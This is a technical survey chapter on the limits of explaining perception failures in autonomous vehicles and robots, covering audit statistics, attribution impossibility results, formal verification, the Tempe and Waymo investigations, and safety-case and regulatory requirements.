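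Methods for explaining robot failures usually start from a task that has already gone wrong. REFLECT, which Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song introduced in 2023, condenses a robot's camera images, sounds and recorded states into a written summary, then uses a language model to explain what went wrong. Human judges accepted its explanations for about 86% of simulated failures and roughly three-quarters of those on a real robot arm.

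In 2024, Jiafei Duan and colleagues presented AHA, a VLM trained on failures that they created by altering successful simulated demonstrations, for example by making the gripper miss an object. AHA scored about 10% higher than the next-best model, GPT-4o. Because the developers caused each failure, they could label it with its real cause, which is an advantage over driving explainers such as BEEF, whose training labels are onlookers' guesses.

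However, both systems explain the event rather than the network. "The gripper closed before it reached the cup" may be correct and useful to a technician, but it doesn't show whether the perception system misjudged the cup's position or the controller moved too early. MIND, which reads a robot model's internal state, comes closer to answering that question, but its written diagnoses were usually wrong. An auditor should treat such an explanation as a lead and check the log for the moment it describes.

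### What readers do with explanations

A useless explanation can be worse than none. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 1,150 people studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its output for new images. Some saw explanations with the examples, some saw none, and a control group saw heat maps that highlighted conspicuous parts of each image without using the classifier. The control group predicted the classifier's output less well than the people who saw no explanation.

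Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct, and their final answers were no more accurate than when they saw the system's confidence score without an explanation. This effect is dangerous in an audit, which is meant to find the cases where the system is wrong.

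In *What Did My Car Say?*, Robert Kaufman and colleagues (2024) studied passengers by showing 232 people simulated drives with correct or faulty explanations. Faulty explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its ability to drive, even though the driving was identical. These effects were larger when the errors were more serious or the situation had more potential for harm.

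Passengers in that study could see the road, so they could notice when an explanation didn't match it. People who judge a review or a dog-breed classifier often have nothing similar to check an explanation against. In the phantom-braking case, a passenger could see that the lorry ahead wasn't slowing, but would have no reason to doubt that the car was braking because of the lorry.

If the driving system itself gives a false explanation, it is reasonable for a passenger to trust it less. With a separate explainer, the passenger may be blaming a competent driving system for the explainer's mistake, and may take over when it would be safer not to. Better explanations can help, as in CW-Net's user studies, where its concepts improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour. But predicting what a car will do is a different task from finding its faults, so a developer who wants to know whether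 an explainer helps auditors has to test that directly. One way is to give engineers a mix of detectors with and without planted faults, provide explanations to only half of the engineers, and tell none of them what to look for.

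## What an audit can and cannot guarantee

An explainer that helps engineers find some faults is useful even if it misses others. An assessor who must approve or block a release also needs to know how much the explanations prove. That depends on the claim they are meant to support, and people can easily move from a modest claim to a strong one without new evidence.

### From a true sentence to a safe car

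Suppose a detector finds a person at the kerb, and an explainer attributes the detection to the zebra crossing. At a minimum, an auditor could claim that the explanation is true of the scene, meaning that there is a crossing in front of the person. She can check this against the frame, or the lidar data if the view is poor, but the detector may still have ignored the crossing.

To show that a crossing affected the model's output, an auditor has to remove the crossing from the frame and compare the result with those of control edits. A clear difference is strong evidence that the crossing affected the output for that frame. But a traffic light beside the crossing may have mattered too, and editing the crossing alone would not reveal that.

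To show that an explanation leaves out no major factor, an auditor would have to vary everything it doesn't mention and find that the model's score hardly moves. Removing one object at a time is not enough, because the score may hold steady as long as either of two objects remains. A scene with 20 objects allows 20 single removals, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations overall. Auditors can test only some of these, so a report that no major factor was left out usually means that they didn't find one.

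Even a complete explanation of a detector's output on one frame covers only that frame. A pedestrian detector might rely on crossings by day and on reflective clothing at night. To extend the explanation to other inputs, auditors need either a random sample of the conditions it is supposed to cover or a mathematical proof for a defined set of inputs.

Even explanations that hold for all inputs would not make the car safe. They might correctly show that the detector depends on zebra crossings and will miss people elsewhere. Safety also depends on how often the detector fails, how the planner responds, and how often the car encounters difficult scenes. Safety standards cover that wider question.

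### Pedestrians without a box

An undetected pedestrian has no output to explain, so an audit that starts from the detector's outputs leaves out the most dangerous errors. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 labelled pedestrians each from the PIE and JAAD datasets. The detector produced no matching box for 1,614 of them in PIE (27%) and 1,253 in JAAD (21%). The audit excluded these people, so its faithfulness scores describe only the pedestrians the detector found.

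The two percentages are not miss rates for a real car. The detector was a small general-purpose model running on shrunken frames, and a box didn't count as a match if it overlapped the person too little. On the other hand, Florez-Zela accepted boxes with confidence as low as 0.001 and ignored people less than 30 pixels tall. The detector would have missed more people with a normal confidence threshold.

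D-RISE can produce a heat map for a missed person if someone supplies the missing box. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the method accepts any box and class as its target and measures how close the detector comes to reporting it under each mask. If hiding a parked van makes a faint detection of the person appear, the van will be among the lowest-scoring parts of the map. If no mask produces even a faint detection, the map will show little. Gradient methods trace back from a detection, so they have no starting point when the detector misses the person.

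Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, look for the stage inside the detector that lost the object. The detectors they studied propose regions that may contain something, adjust the box around each region, score its class and then discard duplicates. A person can disappear in five ways:

- The detector proposes no region that fits the person.
- It proposes a good region but then moves the box off the person.
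- It gives the person the wrong class.
- It treats the person as background.
- It finds the person but discards the box as a duplicate of a worse one with a higher score.

Knowing which stage failed helps engineers repair the right part of a detector. Miller and colleagues found that when a detector drew a box of the right class in slightly the wrong place, the part that scores classes was usually at fault, although an engineer might blame the part that adjusts boxes. They also found that the reasons for misses on standard benchmark photographs did not reliably predict the reasons for misses on images from robots.

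The method identifies the failed component but doesn't show what in the image caused the failure. It requires access to the detector's internals and, like D-RISE, works only if someone already knows where the missed person was. In unlabelled recordings, that information has to come from another source, such as lidar, a second model or a later frame in which the detector finds the person.

### What 300 clean checks prove

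Suppose an auditor picks 300 explanations at random, tests each one and finds none unfaithful. If a share $p$ of all explanations is unfaithful, the chance that 300 random ones all pass is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The result is therefore compatible with nearly 1% of explanations being unfaithful, or about 10,000 in a million frames. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without a failure.

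The bound also applies only to data like the sample. If ten of the 300 frames show night scenes, the auditor has ten clean checks for night driving, and the upper bound there is 26%. Frames from the same drive often show the same people, so 300 frames from a few drives provide less evidence than 300 independent checks. The differences Florez-Zela found between PIE and JAAD are another reason not to apply a result from one setting to another.

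The calculation also assumes that the test catches every unfaithful explanation. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Auditors can also use explanations as an alarm, for example by flagging frames where the explanation changes suddenly. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of the frames with a serious perception fault and goes off in 1% of the others. If one frame in 10,000 has such a fault, a million frames would give these results:

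| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or 0.9%. The alarm is still useful for reviewing recordings, because engineers would find a fault in about one of every 112 flagged frames, compared with one in 10,000 by picking frames at random. It would be far too unreliable to trigger emergency braking, with 111 false alarms for every real fault it caught. For half the flags to be correct, the alarm could go off in only about one of every 11,000 frames without a fault.

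*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) uses explanations of text classifiers to detect tampering, and allows false alarms on 5% of clean inputs. That rate may be reasonable where attacks are common, but if a car or robot had a fault in one frame in 10,000, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct.

### An impossibility theorem

For one family of explanation methods, there is a proof that their output alone cannot guarantee correct conclusions about a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each input feature, such as a pixel, a number $\phi_j$ for its contribution to the output. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference inputs, called the baseline $\mu$:

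$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

The baseline might be a black image or the training data. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, have both properties.

Suppose an auditor uses these numbers to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when feature $j$ changes slightly, such as "the score stays the same" and "the score falls". Let specificity be the probability of a correct decision when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the probability when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on the numbers,

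$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously beyond the small range the auditor is asking about, and that the baseline includes values outside that range. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

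An example with one feature, the brightness of the crossing's stripes, shows why the theorem holds. Brightness is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Two detectors both give a score of 0.3 at brightness 0 and 0.9 at brightness 0.8. Detector A's score reaches 0.9 at brightness 0.5 and then stays level, while detector B's score stays at 0.3 until brightness 0.7 and then climbs steeply. Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for both, but dimming the stripes slightly would lower only B's score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution value.

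This is a worst-case result, so attributions could still be informative for the networks that developers train. But in experiments across eight datasets, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. On the three image datasets, simpler methods such as plain gradients did no better. However, those tests concerned small changes to single pixels, a much finer question than whether a detector relies on zebra crossings. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for very simple functions of correlated features, but also a positive result for methods that credit groups of features, which offers some hope for coarser questions.

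The theorem also does not rule out other methods. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient gives the right answer if the change to the input is small enough. For larger changes, an auditor can run the model many times on altered inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This result assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

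Removing a named object and running the system again applies the same idea with much less computation, because it tests one specific change. D-RISE also relies on repeated runs, and its values don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But Bilodeau and colleagues point out that there was no mathematical account of when RISE and similar methods are reliable.

### What an auditor needs access to

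An auditor who sees only one explanation cannot verify it, because detectors that rely on different parts of the scene can produce the same output. Seeing more explanations doesn't solve this if the developer chooses them, since the developer could try several explainers and show the results that look best.

An auditor can start checking once she can run the system on inputs she chooses. This black-box access is enough to remove objects from the input, make D-RISE maps and test a random sample of frames. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system actually behaves. For a car, they show this only if the auditor queries the version that will be on the road, with all the sensor data it uses.

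*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. An auditor with the network's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, instead of relying on trial and error. She can also trace a missed pedestrian to the stage where the error occurred, or change an internal feature to test whether the network uses it. Training data and the developer's own test results can show her what to test before she sees any explanations. For example, if nearly every pedestrian in the training images is standing at a crossing, she knows to test pedestrians elsewhere.

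Wider access to the network makes each check more informative, but the auditor still needs a representative sample. Even with full access, an auditor who examines 300 frames has evidence from only those frames.

### Explanations with a proof

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a specified region, whereas a test checks one input (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) used verification to produce explanations with a mathematical guarantee.

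A VeriX explanation is a set of pixels $A$. Let $B$ be all the other pixels in the image $x$. In the version that limits each pixel's change separately, the guarantee is

$$x'_A = x_A \ \text{ and } \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i \in B \quad\Rightarrow\quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta.$$

If the pixels in the explanation stay the same and every other pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the output is guaranteed to change by at most $\delta$. For a classifier, the guarantee is that the class stays the same. It covers all of the infinitely many combinations of such changes.

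VeriX builds the explanation one pixel at a time, starting with those that seem to affect the output least. For each pixel, a solver checks whether that pixel and all those already in $B$ could change together without breaking the guarantee. If the solver proves that they can, the pixel joins $B$. If it finds a counterexample, which is an image where such a change breaks the guarantee, the pixel joins the explanation. If the solver reaches an answer for every pixel, removing any single pixel from the finished explanation would break the guarantee. If it runs out of time on a pixel, VeriX adds that pixel to the explanation, which makes the explanation larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

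The VeriX paper compares its method with Anchors, a popular method that selects parts of an image that should be enough for the classifier's decision but gives no proof. For one "keep right" traffic sign, the researchers kept the part Anchors had selected and replaced the rest of the picture. The classifier then identified the image as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence. VeriX explanations are guaranteed to hold within their stated limits, but for traffic signs the comparison allowed each pixel to change by only 0.5%. The proof doesn't cover a change as large as replacing the background.

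Wu and colleagues also tested VeriX on a network that helps an aircraft taxi. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and the network estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline so that a controller can correct its course. The image is greyscale and measures 27 by 54 pixels, and the network has two hidden layers with 20 and 10 units. With changes of up to 5% allowed, the explanations mostly followed the centreline and a more distant line, but they also included an area at the bottom of the image where there was sometimes no line. The researchers suggest that the network has to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present.

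Later methods are faster. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Airbus and other institutions that estimates how far each pixel could push the output, so it can clear many pixels at once. On a small traffic-sign network, FAME took 7 seconds per image, compared with 185 for VeriX+. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, which reuses work from one solver query in the next. The table shows what these methods have handled, though the times come from different computers.

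| Method | Task | Network | Allowed change per pixel | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Aircraft position | Two hidden layers of 10 units | 3% | 2 minutes |
| VeriX | Aircraft position | Small convolutional network | 3% | 2.4 hours |
| VeriX, faster but less exact solver | Traffic signs | About 106,000 activation units | 3% | 2.4 hours |
| FAME | Photographs of 32 × 32 pixels | Small residual network | 0.8% | 32 minutes |
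| FaVeX | Handwritten digits | About 230,000 activation units | 25% | 74 minutes |

The guarantee weakens as networks get larger, as the largest network in the table shows. Its explanations contained an average of 457 of the 784 pixels in each digit image. For 249 of those 457, the solver had neither proved that the pixel could vary nor found a counterexample. The average covers only three images, and the network came from research on training networks to be provably robust. Such training tends to make proofs easier.

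A 1920 by 1080 camera frame has about two million pixels. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best solvers for checking a network together with the machine it controls cannot yet handle networks of the size autonomous systems need. *SoK* (2026) reports that researchers have extended verification to object detectors, but the explanations above are for image classifiers and a network that estimates one distance.

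Even with faster solvers, VeriX would only prove that a detection is unaffected by changes up to a chosen size. Suppose it could handle the pedestrian detector and proved that changing the stripes' brightness by up to 5% never affects the detection. VeriX would then leave the stripes out of the explanation, even though the detector might miss the person without them. Allowing larger changes would help, but the explanation might then include most of the image.

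A proof that some pixels are sufficient doesn't show that the explanation includes every important factor. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features in which holding either the first feature or the other two fixed guarantees the output. Both explanations are correct and neither contains an unnecessary feature, yet they share no features. VeriX would find one or the other depending on the order in which it checked the features.

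For a detector, the guarantee would have to cover the confidence score as well as the class, because a pedestrian whose score fell below the detector's threshold would be left off the object list. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) shows that ordinary formal explanations for boosted decision trees, a different type of model, preserve the class but don't limit how far the confidence can fall.

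The output that VeriX explains may be wrong. If a classifier mistook a bridge's shadow for a stationary vehicle, VeriX could prove which pixels were enough to keep the classifier making that mistake.

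## Accident records, safety cases and regulation

Accident investigators work mainly from recordings of the car's software output at the time of the crash. After a fatal crash in 2018, such recordings revealed a great deal without any heat map or generated explanation.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 72 km/h through Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing, and the car hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's own data:

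| Time before impact | Reported class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
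| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, leaving a single position from which it could not work out direction or speed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to follow the lane, and neither assumption fits a person walking across the road.

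A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could have stopped in time if the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions and predicted from them that she would keep walking. At 2.6 seconds before impact the car was nearly 50 metres away. Uber's limits allowed it to brake at up to 7 m/s², building up to that over 1.4 seconds, which would have stopped it in about 42 metres.

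The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision by braking within those limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. When the pause ended, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of operators, so the perception fault was only part of the cause.

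The investigators could explain the failed predictions because they had the recorded classes and predicted paths and knew the rule that erased an object's history. They checked the car's recorded movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but they depended on data from Uber for the classes and predicted paths.

The woman becomes visible in the video about two seconds before the collision, but the radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. Investigators who visited the site at night also found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests. Someone explaining the collision from the video alone would probably have given a different, plausible reason, such as "the pedestrian appeared suddenly out of the dark."

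The records don't show why the classification kept changing. A saliency method for lidar data might have helped explain this, but even a perfectly faithful map for each frame would not have revealed the deleted history, because that fault was in how the software connected one frame to the next. Uber was able to fix the fault without knowing why the classification kept changing, by keeping an object's history when its class changes.

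### Waymo's cars and school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo self-driving car had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By late November the agency knew of 19 such incidents recorded by the school district in Austin, Texas. In an email to Waymo, it asked whether the company had fixed the software (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

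Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how they predict other road users' intentions. As a result, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, as being in the bus's way, and they drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

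In these cases, "the car slowed because it detected a school bus" could have been a faithful explanation of the first few seconds, but it would not have explained why the car then set off again, which was the dangerous part.

The timing supports Waymo's account. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and it finished installing a correction on 17 November. But other things could also have changed over those weeks, such as the number of school buses on the road. A more direct test would be to replay the recorded encounters with the old prediction method and see whether the cars remain stopped. The recall report mentions successful validation of the correction but does not describe such a test.

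Later events suggest that the explanation was incomplete or that the correction didn't fully work. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was in place. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026.

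At least one later incident seems to have had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an encounter in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

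The wrong answer explains why the car moved, but not what the perception system had detected. The system may have missed the flashing lights, or detected them with too little confidence to act without help. Or the software may send this question at every bus. The system's scores for the bus and its lights before and after the reply would help distinguish these cases, which need different repairs.

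### What NHTSA asked Waymo to explain

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows what a regulator considers useful evidence. For each incident that didn't require a crash report, Waymo had to provide video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. It also had to provide a synchronised rendering of the car's planned path, the paths it predicted for other road users, and its speed and acceleration. NHTSA asked for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to the violation. If the video didn't make the car's behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced the decision.

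NHTSA also asked about the exact software version, every relevant design change, the company's tests, how its cars detect and classify stopped school buses, and how often each vehicle had encountered one. Without the number of encounters, it is hard to tell from a count of violations whether a correction worked. If a fleet had 20 violations in 10,000 encounters before a software change and 20 in 40,000 afterwards, the rate would have fallen by three-quarters even though the count stayed the same.

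A company that fails to answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. But the letter sets no method for producing the explanation or testing whether it is faithful. Other evidence can expose some false explanations. If Waymo said that a car had failed to detect a bus, for example, but the rendering showed the car planning a path around it, investigators could see that the explanation was wrong.

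People outside the agency often can't make this comparison. NHTSA (2026) opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The agency again asked Waymo to explain the car's decisions. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank.

### Records for checking an explanation later

An auditor who wants to test an explanation months after an event has to rerun the system as it was. Let $x_t$ be the sensor data at time $t$ and $m_t$ whatever the system remembers from earlier frames, such as the tracks of moving objects. The output is

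$$y_t = f_v(x_t, m_t, \omega),$$

where $v$ is the version of the system and $\omega$ stands for any random numbers it draws. If the auditor lacks one of these, the rerun may give a different output, and an explanation of the rerun may then be wrong about the original event. She therefore needs the following records:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Raw data from every sensor, with times and calibration | Rerunning the system and editing the scene for counterfactual tests |
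| Versions of the software, network weights, settings and map | Testing the system that was in the car, not its successor |
| Tracks and other memory from earlier frames | Reproducing decisions that depend on the past, as in Tempe |
| Detections, scores, predicted paths and planned trajectory | Checking that the rerun matches and finding the stage that failed |
| Random seeds | Reproducing the output of models with random steps, such as Alpamayo-R1 |
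| The explanation, with the explainer's version, prompt and inputs | Showing what the explainer could have known |
| Every test of the explanation, with its edits and controls | Letting someone else repeat the tests, including the failed ones |

The list of detections should include any that scored below the detector's threshold. A missed pedestrian may have produced a low-scoring detection that the software discarded, which would show that the network had responded to something. The record of explanations should include the versions the developer rejected.

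Storing a network's internal features for every frame would take a huge amount of space. Developers can usually recompute them later from the other records, provided the rerun reproduces the original output. The two outputs may not match to the last digit, because different processors can add numbers in a different order. Auditors should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, and check detections near the threshold especially carefully, since a tiny change there can determine whether the system reports a pedestrian.

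The length of the recording also matters. In Tempe, the seven seconds before impact would have included everything the system recorded about the pedestrian. But a car might stop for a school bus, wait 20 seconds and then drive on. A recording of the last seven seconds would show the car setting off but not what it had detected before it stopped.

### Explanations in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several standards help developers of automated vehicles build one. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash is an example, since Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data, testing and monitoring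 in use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address but gives developers considerable freedom in how they support the case.

Explanations are most useful in a safety case for finding weaknesses. Suppose heat maps suggest that a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings. The developer can list "pedestrian away from a crossing" as a possible triggering condition, the ISO 21448 term for a circumstance that can set off hazardous behaviour. The safety team then collects images of 2,000 such pedestrians and finds that the detector misses 6% of them, compared with 1% of those at crossings. Those rates are the evidence in the safety case, and they would remain valid even if the heat maps were unfaithful.

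Explanations are much harder to use as evidence that a weakness is absent. If none of 300 heat maps highlights the background, a developer might argue that the detector doesn't rely on it. An assessor should then ask how often the same method finds such a fault when someone has planted one, and whether the 300 images represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

*When and How Severely*, by Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA, is an example of evidence aimed at ISO 21448. They tested Alpamayo-R1 under noise, fog and changes in brightness, and used the results to propose two safety limits for each type of driving scene. The first is the highest noise level at which the average error in the planned path stays within 15% of its value on clean images. The second limits how often disturbed images cause a very large change in the path. To measure this, they sorted the runs in which the written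 explanation had changed into six bands by the size of the shift in the path, and counted the two highest bands as severe. The average shifts in those two bands are equivalent to moving every planned position by about 9.5 and 15.5 metres.

The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of all disturbed runs that had both a severe shift and a changed explanation.

| Scene | Highest noise level within the limit | Severe, among runs with a changed explanation | Severe with a changed explanation, among all runs |
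|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Stop signal | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |

A scene can tolerate more noise than others on average and still produce worse failures. A traffic light stays visible in a noisy picture, so the model usually handles it well, but if the model does switch between stopping and driving on, the path changes a great deal. A single noise limit for all driving would hide this difference between scenes.

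Priyadershi and Frtunikj map their results to clauses of ISO 21448. The noise limit helps to specify the conditions in which the system may operate, and the point where it fails identifies a triggering condition. The share of severe shifts helps to assess severity. Both figures then contribute to the criterion for accepting the remaining risk and, through it, to the argument for releasing the system.

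In this argument, explanations only select which runs to examine, but that selection affects the result. Stop signals look worse than intersections in the third column, but the order reverses in the last column because the explanation changed more often at intersections. Neither column includes large shifts where the explanation stayed the same, although the same researchers' earlier results show that the path can shift substantially without any change in the text. A safety case should count every severe shift, whether or not the explanation changed.

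The noise limits also need careful interpretation. The 15% margin is relative, so it allows the average error to grow by 0.37 metres at stop signals but by only 0.20 metres when the car is keeping its lane. This may partly explain why stop signals appear to tolerate more noise. The estimates are uncertain too. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit for lane keeping ranged from 10 to 70, and the limit for stop signals was 70 in only 56% of the samples.

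"Severe" refers to the size of the shift, not to collisions or broken traffic rules, and the study doesn't propose an acceptable number of severe shifts. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call their analysis exploratory and say that automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLA-based planners. An assessor could use their method to decide what to test next, but not to approve a car.

### Different explanations for pilots and investigators

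The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, separates two needs that discussions of driving often mix up. Operational explainability is for people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need information relevant to their task in time to act on it. Development and post-operations explainability is for developers, certification authorities and accident investigators. Developers and investigators can take longer but need far more detail, so the aircraft must record suitable data.

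The Tempe crash shows why one explanation can't serve both operators and investigators. The operator needed a short warning several seconds before impact. A list of changing classifications would only have distracted her, but it was essential to the investigators. A heat map of the camera image wouldn't have helped her at that moment either, but it might have helped an engineer work out later why the classification kept changing.

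A pilot whose aircraft is taxiing off course needs to know whether to trust the system's estimate of its position. A VeriX explanation, which proves that certain pixels are enough to keep the estimate within a set range, is better suited to the engineers who certify the network. EASA's concept paper is guidance for applicants and does not create a general legal duty to prove that every explanation is faithful.

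### European and international rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has little direct effect on cars. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model in the EU, an authority must confirm that the model meets the vehicle rules, a process called type approval. Article 2(2) exempts AI safety components in vehicles subject to this process from nearly all of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain detailed rules under vehicle law. Article 108 does much the same for aviation.

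In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems. A delay alone would make little difference to type-approved cars, because those duties don't apply to them directly.

Adding the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements to vehicle law wouldn't create a duty to give faithful explanations. Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, and Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Neither sets a test of whether an explanation reflects what the network computed. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but it covers uses listed elsewhere in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and not driving a car.

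The UN rules are more specific about automated driving. A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 international agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate 1998 agreement. Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems (UN News, 2026). The drafts relied more on these systems, the safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

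The rules also include duties to report critical and significant occurrences and to equip vehicles with a system that can record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A correction to the draft global regulation, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the group drafting the recording rules also approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026. Investigators in Tempe needed a record of what the perception system detected. Negotiators further amended the recording specifications, so developers will need the adopted texts for the final figures.

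The duties to record data, report incidents and write a safety case all require evidence about how a vehicle behaves. None of them requires a manufacturer to explain why a network missed a particular pedestrian, or to show that any explanation it gives is faithful. The draft guidance for the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, covers the safety case in more detail but adds no obligations. An assessor can still reject an argument that depends on untested explanations.
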